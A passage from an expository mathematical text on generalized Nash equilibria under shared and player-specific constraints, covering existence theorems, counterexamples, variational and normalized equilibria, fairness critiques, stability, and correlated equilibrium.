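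Payoffs must also be continuous in the other players' strategies. *A note on coupled constraint Nash games* (2022) gives an example with no equilibrium, in which each player's cost is a parabola in their own number, minimized at a point that depends on whether the other's number is rational. On $[0,1]$, player 1 wants $\sqrt2/2$ if $x_2$ is rational and $x_2/2$ if it is irrational. Player 2 wants $x_1$ if $x_1$ is irrational and $x_1/2$ if it is rational. If $x_2$ is rational, player 1 picks $\sqrt2/2$, which is irrational, so player 2 would switch to $\sqrt2/2$ too. If $x_2$ is irrational, player 1 picks $x_2/2$, which is also irrational, so player 2 would switch from $x_2$ to $x_2/2$.

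### Prices and budgets

Arrow and Debreu needed the theorem to show that a competitive market has prices at which demand doesn't exceed supply. What a consumer can afford depends on prices and firms' profits, which other agents determine, so a budget is a player-specific constraint that Nash's theorem doesn't cover.

Their game has three types of player. Firms choose production plans to maximise profit at the current prices. Consumers choose what to buy, and how much labour to supply, to maximise utility within their budgets. A fictitious "market participant" chooses the prices $p$, which are nonnegative and add up to one, to maximise $p \cdot z$, where $z_h$ is the demand for good $h$ minus its supply. The market participant therefore gains by raising the prices of scarce goods and lowering the prices of goods in surplus.

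In equilibrium, consumers spend their whole income because they always want more of something. Adding up their budgets gives $p \cdot z = 0$. The market participant could get $z_h$ by putting all the price weight on good $h$. Since it can't do better than zero, no $z_h$ is positive, which means no good is in short supply. Any good in surplus must have a price of zero, because otherwise $p \cdot z$ would be negative.

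Most of the remaining work is making the game satisfy the theorem's hypotheses. Firms might choose plans that lose money, leaving their shareholders unable to afford anything, so Arrow and Debreu treat a consumer's share of total profits as zero whenever it would be negative. This makes no difference in equilibrium, because firms can always avoid a loss by shutting down. Quantities have no upper limit, so Arrow and Debreu also restrict the strategy sets to a large cube and show that this doesn't affect the equilibrium.

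Lower semicontinuity requires a stronger assumption. Suppose a consumer owns one loaf of bread and nothing else, and the price of bread falls towards zero. At any positive price, the consumer can afford at most one loaf, but at a price of zero they can afford ten. To prevent such jumps, Arrow and Debreu assume that every consumer could live on less of every good than they own. Each consumer can then afford some bundle with money left over, whatever the prices. Arrow and Debreu call this assumption "clearly unrealistic", and their second theorem replaces it with the milder requirement that everyone can supply some kind of labour that is always productive, along with further conditions on production and tastes.

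### A game without an equilibrium

Two players each choose a number in $[0,1]$. Player 1 minimises $(x_1 - x_2)^2$, so it wants to match player 2. Player 2 maximises $x_2$ subject to $x_1 x_2 \le 0$, a constraint that applies only to player 2.

If player 1 chooses 0, player 2 can choose 1, and player 1 then wants to move to 1. If player 1 chooses any positive number, player 2 must choose 0, and player 1 then wants to move to 0. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although player 2's feasible set is always nonempty, closed and convex. Lower semicontinuity fails because the feasible set is $\{0\}$ for every positive $x_1$ but jumps to $[0,1]$ at $x_1 = 0$.

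Some profiles still come arbitrarily close to being equilibria. At $(\sqrt\epsilon, 0)$, player 2 has no other feasible strategy, and player 1 can gain only $\epsilon$ by moving to 0.

If the constraint is relaxed to $x_1 x_2 \le d$, with $d$ between 0 and 1, player 2 chooses the smaller of 1 and $d/x_1$. Player 1 matches player 2's choice, so the only equilibrium is $(\sqrt d, \sqrt d)$. As $d$ falls to 0, this equilibrium approaches $(0,0)$, which is not an equilibrium of the original game because player 2 would switch to 1.

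Facchinei and Kanzow cite a theorem that, in a game that depends on a parameter, limits of equilibria are equilibria if payoffs are continuous and the feasible sets are upper and lower semicontinuous jointly in the parameter and the other players' strategies. Here semicontinuity fails when $d$ and $x_1$ reach zero. This failure matters for numerical work because software usually allows small constraint violations. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a program could report $(0.01, 0.01)$ as the solution to a problem that has none.

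The relaxed game has an equilibrium because it satisfies the Slater condition, which requires that a player can always satisfy the constraints with strict inequality. For any positive $d$, player 2 can choose 0, which makes $x_1 x_2$ strictly less than $d$. When $d = 0$, the condition fails because $x_1 x_2$ is never negative.

Dutang writes the constraints as $g_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \ge 0$ and shows that strict feasibility implies lower semicontinuity when each $g_i$ is continuous, and concave in the player's own strategy. Suppose the others' strategies converge to a limit, where $z$ is feasible and $s$ is strictly feasible. A mixture with weight $1-t$ on $z$ and a small weight $t$ on $s$ is strictly feasible at the limit, so it stays feasible when the others' strategies change slightly. Letting $t$ shrink to zero as the others' strategies approach the limit gives a sequence of feasible strategies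 that converges to $z$. In the market model, the bundle that leaves some money unspent serves as $s$.

The Slater condition is sufficient for lower semicontinuity but not necessary. For example, a rule that fixes one of a player's choices at a constant leaves no slack, but lower semicontinuity still holds because the feasible set does not change with the other players' strategies.

If the original constraint $x_1 x_2 \le 0$ applies to both players, $(0,1)$ is an equilibrium. Player 2 has the best possible outcome. Player 1 would prefer to play 1, but any positive number would violate its constraint while player 2 plays 1, so it stays at 0 and has the highest possible cost.

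A game can also lack an equilibrium because some feasible sets are empty. Jordan and Kamgarpour, in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, give an example in which two players each choose a number in $[0,1]$ and want it as low as possible. Player 1 must satisfy $x_2 \ge \tfrac12$, and player 2 must satisfy $x_1 \ge \tfrac12$. At any profile that satisfies both constraints, player 1 can drop to 0 without violating its own, but this leaves player 2 with no feasible strategy. No equilibrium exists, although all the payoffs and constraints are linear. If both players must satisfy both constraints, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ is an equilibrium.

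### Convex shared constraints

In *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, Rosen (1965) proved that an equilibrium exists under shared constraints without requiring lower semicontinuity. The set $C$ of permitted profiles must be nonempty, compact and convex, which makes the game jointly convex. Each player's payoff must be continuous, and concave in that player's own strategy.

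The proof has the players respond together instead of separately. For profiles $x$ and $y$, let

$$f(x, y) = \sum_i u_i(y_i, x_{-i}).$$

Each term of the sum $f(x,y)$ is the payoff player $i$ would get by switching to $y_i$ while everyone else stays at $x$. For a given $x$, the set of $y$ in $C$ that maximise $f(x,y)$ is convex because a sum of concave functions is concave. Limits of maximisers are maximisers because $C$ does not depend on $x$. Kakutani's theorem then gives a profile $x^*$ in $C$ that maximises $f(x^*, y)$ over $y$ in $C$. If player $i$ could gain by a feasible deviation $y_i$, the profile $(y_i, x_{-i}^*)$ would be in $C$ and would increase $f$, since only player $i$'s term changes. This would contradict the fact that $x^*$ is a maximiser, so $x^*$ is an equilibrium.

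In the earlier example of two players sharing a link, with ideal points 1 and $\tfrac12$ and a capacity of 1, this construction gives $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$. This is one of infinitely many equilibria, and one of those Rosen called normalized.

Rosen's theorem does not allow player-specific constraints and requires $C$ to be convex as a whole, whereas Debreu's allows them and requires convexity only of each player's feasible set. However, Rosen's theorem allows players to have no feasible response to some of the others' choices, which Debreu's does not. In the earlier example of a link with three users, two users can leave the third without a feasible claim. If each user's strategy set includes every claim up to the full capacity, this game violates Debreu's conditions but meets Rosen's.

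Rosen's theorem also allows the feasible sets to jump. *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (Calderón and Cotrina, 2023) gives an example in which player 1 chooses a point in a half-disc and player 2 chooses a height between 0 and 1. The permitted profiles form a solid half-cone, with its tip directly above a corner of the half-disc. Player 2 may choose any height at that corner, but only 0 at every other point on the curved edge. When player 1 moves along the edge and reaches the corner, player 2's feasible set therefore jumps from $\{0\}$ to $[0,1]$, just as in the game without an equilibrium. But the half-cone is convex, so Rosen's theorem guarantees an equilibrium whenever the payoffs meet the theorem's conditions.

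Rosen's theorem therefore doesn't follow directly from Debreu's. Calderón and Cotrina derive it from an ordinary game with two artificial players. One chooses $x$ in $C$ to be as close as possible to $y$, and the other chooses $y$ in $C$ to maximise $f(x,y)$. Both strategy sets are fixed, so the classical theorem gives a Nash equilibrium. In that equilibrium $x = y$, and this profile is an equilibrium of Rosen's game.

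Rosen's proof needs concave payoffs because a sum of quasi-concave functions may not be quasi-concave. Calderón and Cotrina describe later work that used variational inequalities to extend the result to quasi-concave payoffs.

The convexity of $C$ is a more serious restriction. Facchinei and Kanzow expect it to hold in practice mainly when the shared constraints are linear. Even the cap of $\tfrac14$ on the probability of mutual defection makes $C$ nonconvex. The pairs $(1, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac14, 1)$ both satisfy $q_1 q_2 \le \tfrac14$, but their midpoint $(\tfrac58, \tfrac58)$ gives a probability of about 0.39. Debreu's theorem still covers this game, because each player can always cooperate, which reduces the probability of mutual defection to zero, strictly below the cap.

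### Shared constraints that are not convex

When shared constraints satisfy neither Rosen's conditions nor Debreu's, even a very simple one can prevent an equilibrium. Suppose three users each choose between servers A and B, and neither server can take all three. User 1 wants to be on the same server as user 2, user 2 with user 3, and user 3 with user 1. Without the capacity limit, all three could choose A and be satisfied.

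If the rule bans all three users from choosing the same server, no equilibrium exists even in mixed strategies. The probability that all three choose A is zero only if someone chooses B for certain. Likewise, someone must choose A for certain. The remaining user can choose either server, so it joins the user it wants to be with. But that user prefers the one who is now alone, and can move because the other two are on different servers. The user it joins then moves for the same reason, and the cycle continues.

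This game has no equilibrium, even though the constraint is shared and every player's feasible set is convex and nonempty at every permitted profile. These properties therefore don't guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The permitted mixed profiles form a closed loop of six line segments, and the players can move around it forever as each responds to the others.

Jordan and Kamgarpour look for conditions under which an equilibrium exists even if $C$ is not convex. They write the shared constraints as $c_j(x) \ge \alpha_j$ and require each $c_j$, like each payoff, to be concave in every player's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. This makes each player's feasible set convex but allows products such as $x_1 x_2$.

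An additional condition applies at the boundary. At every permitted profile where some $c_j$ binds, each player must be able to change their own strategy in a direction that increases every binding $c_j$ at a positive rate. The server game violates this condition. When users 1 and 2 are on A and user 3 is on B, the probability that all three are on A is zero, and neither user 1 nor user 2 can change it.

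Two regions in the unit square illustrate the conditions. The region

$$(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) \ge 0$$

consists of two smaller squares that touch at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. At that point a small move by one player has no effect on the constraint, so the boundary condition fails. Player 2's feasible set is $[0,\tfrac12]$ when $x_1$ is just below $\tfrac12$, and all of $[0,1]$ when $x_1 = \tfrac12$, so lower semicontinuity fails too.

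The proof fails for this example, but the example still has an equilibrium whenever payoffs are continuous and concave in each player's own strategy. Restricting play to either small square gives an ordinary game, which has an equilibrium. If either square has an equilibrium away from the centre, it is also an equilibrium of the full game, because concavity ensures that no player can gain by crossing the midpoint. If the centre is the only equilibrium of both squares, no player can gain by moving from it in either direction, so it is an equilibrium of the full game.

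Their other region is

$$\tfrac1{111} \le (x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) \le \tfrac1{11},$$

which consists of two separate curved pieces on opposite sides of the centre. It isn't convex, so Rosen's theorem doesn't apply. If $x_1 = \tfrac12$, player 2 has no feasible strategy, so Debreu's doesn't apply either. But the boundary condition holds, because neither player can be at exactly $\tfrac12$ and only one of the two limits can bind at a time.

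The proof is meant to show that each connected piece of the permitted region is contractible. With two players, one first slides $x_2$ to the centre of player 2's feasible set while $x_1$ stays fixed. One then slides $x_1$ to the middle of its range while keeping $x_2$ at the centre of player 2's feasible set, which changes with $x_1$. This shrinks the piece to a point without leaving it.

The usual best-response map doesn't work on such a region, because players who respond simultaneously can leave it. On the shared link, if both players start at 0, their best responses are 1 and $\tfrac12$, which together exceed the capacity. Jordan and Kamgarpour therefore let the players respond one after another, so that every step stays inside the region. They subtract a small multiple of $\|x_i\|^2$ from each player's payoff to make best responses unique. The combined map is then continuous, and a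 continuous map from a compact, contractible set to itself has a fixed point. At that point no player moves, so it is an equilibrium of the modified game. Letting the subtracted term shrink to zero gives an equilibrium of the original game.

This argument works for two players who each choose a single number, as in both example regions. It also shows that the region with two pieces has at least one equilibrium in each piece. But Jordan and Kamgarpour state the theorem for any number of players and for strategies with several coordinates, and it is false in that generality.

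For a counterexample, let two players each choose an arrow in the plane with length at most 1, and require the inner product $\langle x_1, x_2 \rangle$ to be at least $\tfrac12$. The constraint is linear in each player's arrow. The boundary condition also holds, because adding a small multiple of the other player's arrow to one's own always increases the inner product. Let $R$ be an anticlockwise turn of 30 degrees, and let the payoffs be

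$$u_1 = \langle x_1, R x_2 \rangle, \qquad u_2 = \langle x_2, R x_1 \rangle.$$

Each player wants to point their arrow 30 degrees anticlockwise from the other's. A best response always has length 1, so both arrows would have length 1 in equilibrium. The best response to an arrow of length 1 is exactly 30 degrees anticlockwise from it, which the constraint allows because the inner product is then about 0.87. No equilibrium exists, because each arrow would have to be 30 degrees anticlockwise from the other, which is impossible.

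The general proof fails here because the permitted region is not contractible. The two arrows can turn together through a full circle, and no continuous change within the region shrinks that circle to a point. The proof moves each player's strategy in turn to the centre of its feasible set, which is supposed to leave only one profile. In this game those moves line up the two arrows, but the pair can still point in any direction.

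One could repair the theorem by requiring each player's direction at the boundary to stay within that player's own strategy set. The Slater condition would then hold for every player at every permitted profile, so a small change by the others could never leave a player without a feasible strategy. Large changes couldn't either, because a series of small changes can connect any two combinations of the others' strategies. But then all of Debreu's conditions would hold, so his theorem would already guarantee an equilibrium.

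## Many equilibria under a shared constraint, and how one is selected

When players share a convex constraint, an equilibrium usually exists, and if the constraint binds there are usually infinitely many. On the shared link, for example, player 1 wants the whole unit of capacity, player 2 wants half of it, and $(a, 1-a)$ is an equilibrium for every $a$ from $\tfrac12$ to 1. According to Facchinei and Kanzow, many economists think a generalized game makes sense only if its equilibrium is unique. Anyone who wants a prediction, or an allocation that a network operator can apply, has to select one equilibrium.

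### A separate multiplier for each player

Suppose player $i$ minimises a cost $\theta_i(x)$ and the shared constraint is $g(x) \le 0$, with both functions convex in the player's own strategy. At a best response, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions hold for some multiplier $\lambda_i$:

$$\nabla_{x_i}\theta_i(x) + \lambda_i \nabla_{x_i} g(x) = 0, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad g(x) \le 0, \quad \lambda_i\, g(x) = 0.$$

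The first equation sets what player $i$ would gain from a small change equal to $\lambda_i$ times the capacity the change would use. The last one makes the multiplier zero whenever the constraint has slack. The Slater condition guarantees that the multiplier exists, and convexity makes the conditions sufficient for a best response.

In equilibrium these conditions hold for all players at once. The players have the same $g$, but each has its own multiplier, and no equation connects one player's multiplier to another's. On the link, $g(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, and the conditions at $(a, 1-a)$ give

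$$\lambda_1 = 2(1-a), \qquad \lambda_2 = 2a - 1.$$

Both are nonnegative exactly when $a$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 1. At $(0.7, 0.3)$, for instance, extra capacity is worth 0.6 per unit to player 1 and 0.4 to player 2.

There are four unknowns, two strategies and two multipliers, but only three equations: one first-order condition per player and $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. This leaves one degree of freedom. With $N$ players who each choose one number, there are $N-1$ degrees of freedom, so three users of one link have a two-dimensional set of equilibria. If every multiplier is positive and every player's number affects $g$, then after a small move from an equilibrium along the boundary, each multiplier can adjust to satisfy its player's first-order condition and stay positive, so the new profile is also an equilibrium.

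Facchinei and Kanzow state a more general result. Suppose that at an equilibrium of a jointly convex game, the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, all their multipliers are positive, and at least one constraint binds two players. Even in this well-behaved case, the equilibrium is not isolated, meaning that there are others arbitrarily close to it. They write the KKT conditions as a system with as many equations as unknowns. Two rows of its Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) are identical because two players have the same constraint, so the matrix is singular.

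Singularity alone doesn't prove the result. In one counterexample, each player on the link also chooses an unconstrained number $y_i$. Player 1's cost gains the term $y_1[(x_2 - \tfrac14)^2 + y_2^2]$, and player 2's gains $(y_2 - y_1)^2$. Player 1 has a best response only if the bracket is zero, so $x_2 = \tfrac14$ and $y_2 = 0$. Player 2 sets $y_2 = y_1$, so $y_1 = 0$ as well, and the only equilibrium has $x = (\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$. The general result also needs the remaining equations to be independent, a condition that fails only in rather contrived games like this one.

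### The variational equilibrium

One way to select an equilibrium is to require all players to have the same multiplier on the shared constraint, which gives a variational equilibrium. On the link, $2(1-a) = 2a-1$ gives $a = \tfrac34$, so the variational equilibrium is $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$, with common multiplier $\tfrac12$.

The name comes from a variational inequality. Let $C$ be the set of permitted profiles, and let $F(x)$ list the gradient of each player's cost in that player's own strategy. The problem is to find $x^*$ in $C$ such that

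$$F(x^*)^\top (y - x^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y \in C.$$

In a jointly convex game with differentiable costs and constraints, a generalized Nash equilibrium with a common multiplier solves this inequality, and a solution that satisfies the KKT conditions is such an equilibrium. This is because $x^*$ solves the inequality exactly when it minimises the linear function $F(x^*)^\top y$ over $y$ in $C$. The KKT conditions for that minimisation are $F(x^*) + \lambda \nabla g(x^*) = 0$, with $\lambda \ge 0$ and $\lambda g(x^*) = 0$. These are the players' own KKT conditions with every $\lambda_i$ equal to $\lambda$.

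The full set of generalized Nash equilibria solves a quasi-variational inequality instead. The formula is the same, but each $y_i$ only has to be feasible against the others' current strategies, so the set of comparison points changes with $x^*$. At $(0.7, 0.3)$, $F = (-0.6, -0.4)$ and the comparison points satisfy $y_1 \le 0.7$ and $y_2 \le 0.3$, so the quasi-variational inequality holds. The variational inequality also compares $(0.7, 0.3)$ with $(0.8, 0.2)$, which moves a tenth of a unit from player 2 to player 1. The inner product is then $-0.06 + 0.04 = -0.02$, which is negative, so $(0.7, 0.3)$ fails the variational inequality.

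Facchinei and Kanzow call variational equilibria "more socially stable" because they withstand this larger set of changes. But neither player can make that transfer alone, and player 2 would lose from it, so it threatens $(0.7, 0.3)$ only if player 1 can compensate player 2.

It matters that the inequality adds up the players' gains and losses. Goktas and Greenwald (2022), in *Exploitability Minimization in Games and Beyond*, give a stricter definition, in which no single player may gain by switching to its own part of any permitted profile. On the link, player 1 could then switch to 1, its part of $(1, 0)$, and player 2 to $\tfrac12$, its part of $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, so no permitted profile would qualify. Their algorithms use the sum over players, which gives the usual variational equilibrium.

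A game with differentiable payoffs has a variational equilibrium whenever it meets the conditions of Rosen's existence theorem, because the profile constructed in the proof solves the variational inequality.

### When the selection leaves only one

There is at most one variational equilibrium if $F$ is strictly monotone, which means that $(F(x) - F(y))^\top(x - y) > 0$ for any two different profiles $x$ and $y$ in $C$. If two different profiles $x$ and $y$ both solved the variational inequality, then $F(x)^\top(y-x)$ and $F(y)^\top(x-y)$ would both be nonnegative. Adding them gives $(F(x)-F(y))^\top(x-y) \le 0$, which contradicts strict monotonicity. On the link, $(F(x)-F(y))^\top(x-y) = 2\|x-y\|^2$, so $F$ is strictly monotone.

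Roughly, strict monotonicity requires each player's marginal cost to depend more on that player's own strategy than on everyone else's. Facchinei and Kanzow consider this a strong requirement. Suppose two players split one unit of capacity, neither can hold a negative amount, and each has the cost $(x_i - 2)^2 + c\,x_1x_2$, where $c$ measures how much they interfere with each other. For any $c$ from 0 to 3, every split of the whole unit is a generalized Nash equilibrium. The variational ones depend on $c$:

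- If $c$ is below 2, $F$ is strictly monotone and only the equal split is variational.
- At $c = 2$, the players' multipliers agree at every split, so every equilibrium is variational and the rule selects nothing.
- At $c = 3$, three equilibria are variational: the equal split, and the two in which one player takes everything.

At $(1, 0)$ with $c = 3$, the common multiplier is 2. Player 2 would gain only 1 per unit of extra capacity, so it would not buy any at a price of 2.

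### Rosen's weights

Rosen's own concept, the normalized equilibrium, allows the multipliers to differ in fixed proportions. A generalized Nash equilibrium is normalized if there are positive weights $r_i$ with

$$r_1\lambda_1 = r_2\lambda_2 = \dots = r_N\lambda_N.$$

Equivalently, it is a variational equilibrium of the game in which each player's cost is $r_i\theta_i$. Some authors use the name only when the weights are equal, which makes it a synonym for variational equilibrium.

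If player 2's weight on the link is $r$ times player 1's, the normalized equilibrium has

$$a = \frac{2 + r}{2 + 2r}.$$

As $r$ increases from near zero towards infinity, $a$ falls from near 1 towards $\tfrac12$. Every equilibrium except the two ends of the segment is therefore normalized for some weights. At each end, one player has all it wants, so its multiplier is zero while the other player's is positive, and no positive weights can make the two equal.

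*The Limits of "Fairness" of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Hall, Dörfler and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version of this fact, which is that with a single shared constraint, weights can reach every equilibrium at which all the multipliers are positive. With several constraints they usually cannot, because the same weights have to equalise the multipliers on every constraint. If $m$ constraints bind and each player can affect them independently, the equilibria typically form a set of dimension $m(N-1)$, but the weights have only $N-1$ free ratios.

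Rosen also proposed a dynamic model in which players continuously adjust their strategies to improve their payoffs. The weights are their speeds of adjustment. Once the link is full, the player whose marginal payoff times speed is larger gains capacity at the other's expense until the two products are equal. If player 2 adjusts twice as fast as player 1, they settle at $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. In the original game, however, a player who already holds capacity never has to give it up.

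### The case for a common price

The main argument for equal multipliers treats them as prices. Kulkarni (2019) explains in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* that an administrator could bring about any equilibrium by charging each player its own multiplier per unit of the resource. If both players face a price of $\tfrac12$ per unit on the link, player 1 minimises $(x_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12 x_1$ and asks for $\tfrac34$, while player 2 asks for $\tfrac14$. Total demand then equals capacity, so nobody has to enforce the limit.

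To get $(0.7, 0.3)$, the administrator would have to charge player 1 a price of 0.6 and player 2 a price of 0.4. It can't do this if the players are anonymous, so only the variational equilibrium is available. Even if it can tell them apart, player 2 could buy extra capacity at 0.4 and resell it to player 1 for 0.5. This is a good argument for the variational equilibrium when someone sells the resource, but if the capacity only limits what people can use, nobody pays a price and the multipliers need not be equal.

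Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012) add a more formal argument in *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*. A refinement is a stricter definition that keeps only some equilibria, and it is of little use if it sometimes keeps none. They give sufficient conditions under which a game with a generalized Nash equilibrium also has a variational one. To prove this, they construct one function whose zeros are the generalized Nash equilibria and another whose zeros are the variational equilibria, and show that both have the same Brouwer degree, a signed count of zeros. If the degree isn't zero, both functions have a zero, so both kinds of equilibrium exist.

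When $C$ is compact and payoffs are concave, Rosen's theorem guarantees a variational equilibrium, so these conditions matter mostly for unbounded strategies. Suppose player 1 gains 1 per unit of capacity used, player 2 gains 2, and each may choose any real number as long as $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Every profile that uses the whole capacity is a generalized Nash equilibrium, but the multipliers are always 1 and 2, so none is variational.

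If the amounts can't be negative, a variational equilibrium does exist, and it gives everything to player 2. This maximises total utility. Kulkarni proves that a variational equilibrium always does so when each player's utility depends only on its own share, because the KKT conditions with a common multiplier are then the same as the conditions for maximising the total. Other equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient. For example, even if player 2 gained a million per unit, giving everything to player 1 would still be an equilibrium. On the original link, total cost is $\tfrac18$ at the variational equilibrium and $\tfrac14$ at either end of the segment.

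*A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) notes that in potential games, every variational equilibrium is a stationary point of the potential over the permitted profiles. But the potential need not equal total welfare, and the efficiency result fails when players affect one another's utility. Suppose two players share one unit, player 1's utility is $2x_1 + 99x_2$, and player 2's is $x_2$. Player 1 gains more from its own use than player 2 does, so the variational equilibrium gives player 1 everything, for a total utility of 2. Giving everything to player 2 would produce 100. Kulkarni shows that the ratio of equilibrium welfare to the maximum can be arbitrarily close to zero.

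### Dependence on the scale of payoffs

Doubling player 2's cost on the link to $2(x_2-\tfrac12)^2$ does not change how player 2 ranks outcomes or lotteries over outcomes. The set of generalized Nash equilibria also stays the same, but the variational equilibrium moves to $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, as Facchinei and Kanzow point out.

Hall and colleagues explain the difference in terms of social choice theory. If player $i$'s cost $\theta_i$ becomes $\alpha_i\theta_i + \beta_i$, with $\alpha_i > 0$, its multiplier becomes $\alpha_i\lambda_i$. Every profile that satisfied the players' separate KKT conditions still does, but equal multipliers stay equal only if all the $\alpha_i$ are the same. Choosing the variational equilibrium therefore assumes that a unit of cost means the same for every player. This is reasonable for money, where converting everyone's costs from pounds to pence has no effect.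 It is much harder to justify when the costs are penalties for missing a target and an engineer chose the weights.

They list applications whose designers have defended variational equilibria as fair, including traffic routing, energy trading, autonomous driving and supply chains. Their own example is electric cars that share a limited supply of charge. Cars with worse fuel economy need more charge per kilometre, and if the cost functions reflect this, the rule can give those cars more. Starting the three cars at charge levels of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, instead of all empty, also gives the first car a considerably larger share. A planner may want either result, but equal multipliers don't make it fair.

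A player may also exaggerate its cost. If player 2 on the link reports ten times its true cost and the operator believes it, player 2's share rises from 0.25 to about 0.45, and its true cost falls from 0.0625 to about 0.002. But if player 2 has to pay the common price, exaggerating raises that price from 0.5 to about 0.91 and player 2's cost including payment from about 0.19 to 0.42. So an operator who computes the variational equilibrium without charging for capacity lacks a deterrent to exaggeration that a real market has.

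Hall and colleagues instead propose choosing a fairness criterion first and then finding the generalized Nash equilibrium that does best on it. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' improvements over some benchmark, is one criterion that does not depend on scale. Multiplying one player's cost by a constant multiplies every product by the same constant, so the best equilibrium doesn't change. In a test with two identical cars, only this criterion, of the three they compared, still split the charge equally after they tripled one car's cost.

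In the link example, if the benchmark gives neither player any capacity, the product is $a^2(2-a)(1-a)$, and the equilibrium that maximizes it is about $(0.61, 0.39)$. If the benchmark is an equal split, player 2 already has all the capacity it wants, and the solution is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The selected equilibrium therefore depends on the choice of benchmark, as it previously depended on the choice of scale. With one shared constraint, a planner can search for the best equilibrium by varying Rosen's weights, but Hall and colleagues leave larger problems with several constraints open.

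The variational equilibrium remains popular largely because it is easier to compute than other equilibria. *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2018) argues that it "does not always have a clear advantage" over the others, but that they are harder to compute and less well understood. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) still considers only variational equilibria because the full set is difficult to characterise.

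### Player-specific constraints

A common multiplier makes sense only for a common constraint. If each broadband line has to guarantee its own data rate, each line's multiplier measures the marginal effect of a different constraint, so there is no reason for the multipliers to be equal. There is also no single set $C$ that determines every player's feasible deviations. Goktas and Greenwald accordingly note that only jointly convex constraints guarantee a variational equilibrium.

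Converting player-specific constraints into a shared one doesn't solve the problem, because the rule can then select a point that wasn't an equilibrium before the conversion. For example, when only player 2 has to respect the link's capacity, the only equilibrium is $(1, 0)$, but after the conversion the rule selects $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$.

### What happens when the game changes slightly

In *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums*, Tang and Zhang (2026) study how equilibria and their multipliers respond to small changes in costs and constraints. They call a solution with a common multiplier a consensus equilibrium. Under the strongest property they consider, any small enough change leaves exactly one solution near the old one, at a distance at most proportional to the size of the change. This property concerns errors in the model, not whether players would return to the equilibrium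 after leaving it.

Let $G$ be the matrix of derivatives of the players' first-order conditions with respect to the strategies, and let $A$ contain the gradients of the binding constraints, one per row. If every binding constraint has a positive multiplier, a consensus equilibrium has this property exactly when the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} G^\top & -A^\top \\ A & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

is nonsingular. For the link, $G$ has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and $A = (1, 1)$. The determinant is 4, so the variational equilibrium is stable. If the capacity rises to 1.02, it moves to $(0.76, 0.26)$ and the multiplier falls to 0.48. The earlier example with interference fails the test at $c = 2$, where every split is variational.

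Tang and Zhang also give a sufficient condition that covers binding constraints with a multiplier of zero. It requires the gradients of all binding constraints to be linearly independent. It also requires $d^\top G d$ to be positive for every nonzero joint change $d$ that, to first order, leaves constraints with positive multipliers unchanged and does not violate the other binding constraints.

When each player has a separate multiplier, the corresponding test requires the gradients of all binding constraints, listed player by player, to be linearly independent. A constraint that binds two players appears twice in that list, so the test fails. The same repetition produces the continuum of equilibria.

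The stability result for common multipliers assumes that the constraint changes in the same way for everyone. Suppose instead that player 1 must keep the total at or below 1, but player 2's limit is $1 + \delta$ for some tiny $\delta > 0$. Whenever the total is 1, player 2 can still increase its use, and it does so until it has the $\tfrac12$ it wants. The only equilibrium is then $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. If player 1 has the slightly looser limit instead, the only equilibrium is $(1, 0)$. The variational equilibrium disappears however small the difference between the limits is.

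## Correlated equilibrium when deviations must be feasible

Players who choose independently under a shared constraint can have infinitely many equilibria and no way to settle on one. A mediator can coordinate them by recommending an action to each player. Without constraints, this coordination also makes equilibria much easier to compute, but coupled constraints remove much of that advantage.

### Recommendations from a mediator

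Suppose a mediator draws an outcome $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ from a distribution $z$ that everyone knows, and privately tells each player $i$ to play $a_i$. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. Aumann introduced the concept in 1974. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' recommendations are independent.

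Boufous and colleagues illustrate it with the game of Chicken:

| | Player 2 is peaceful | Player 2 is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is peaceful** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Player 1 is aggressive** | 10, 3 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each player is peaceful with probability $\tfrac35$ and gets 6. A mediator can do better. Let $z_{PA}$ be the probability that it tells player 1 to be peaceful and player 2 to be aggressive, and so on. If player 1 hears "peaceful", disobeying gains 2 when player 2 is peaceful and loses 3 when player 2 is aggressive. If player 1 hears "aggressive", disobeying loses 2 or gains 3. Player 1 therefore obeys if

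$$3 z_{PA} \ge 2 z_{PP} \quad \text{and} \quad 2 z_{AP} \ge 3 z_{AA}.$$

Player 2 has two similar conditions. Under these conditions, the distribution with the highest total payoff assigns probability $\tfrac37$ to mutual peace and $\tfrac27$ to each of the two unequal outcomes. Each player's expected payoff is then about 7.14.

All these conditions are linear in $z$, so the correlated equilibria form a convex polytope, and a linear programme can find the best one for any linear objective. A player with $s$ actions adds only $s(s-1)$ inequalities. Nash equilibrium also requires $z$ to be a product of independent probabilities, which is not a linear condition.

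In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide before they hear their recommendation whether to obey it or commit to another strategy. This allows fewer deviations, so there are more equilibria, and the conditions are still linear.

### Safe deviations

Bernasconi and colleagues add their constraints on expected cost, which now cap each entry in player $i$'s list of costs $c_i(a)$ at zero. A deviation $\phi_i$ gives, for each recommendation $b$, the probability $\phi_i(b, a_i)$ of playing action $a_i$ instead. If player $i$ uses it and the others obey, the distribution of outcomes becomes

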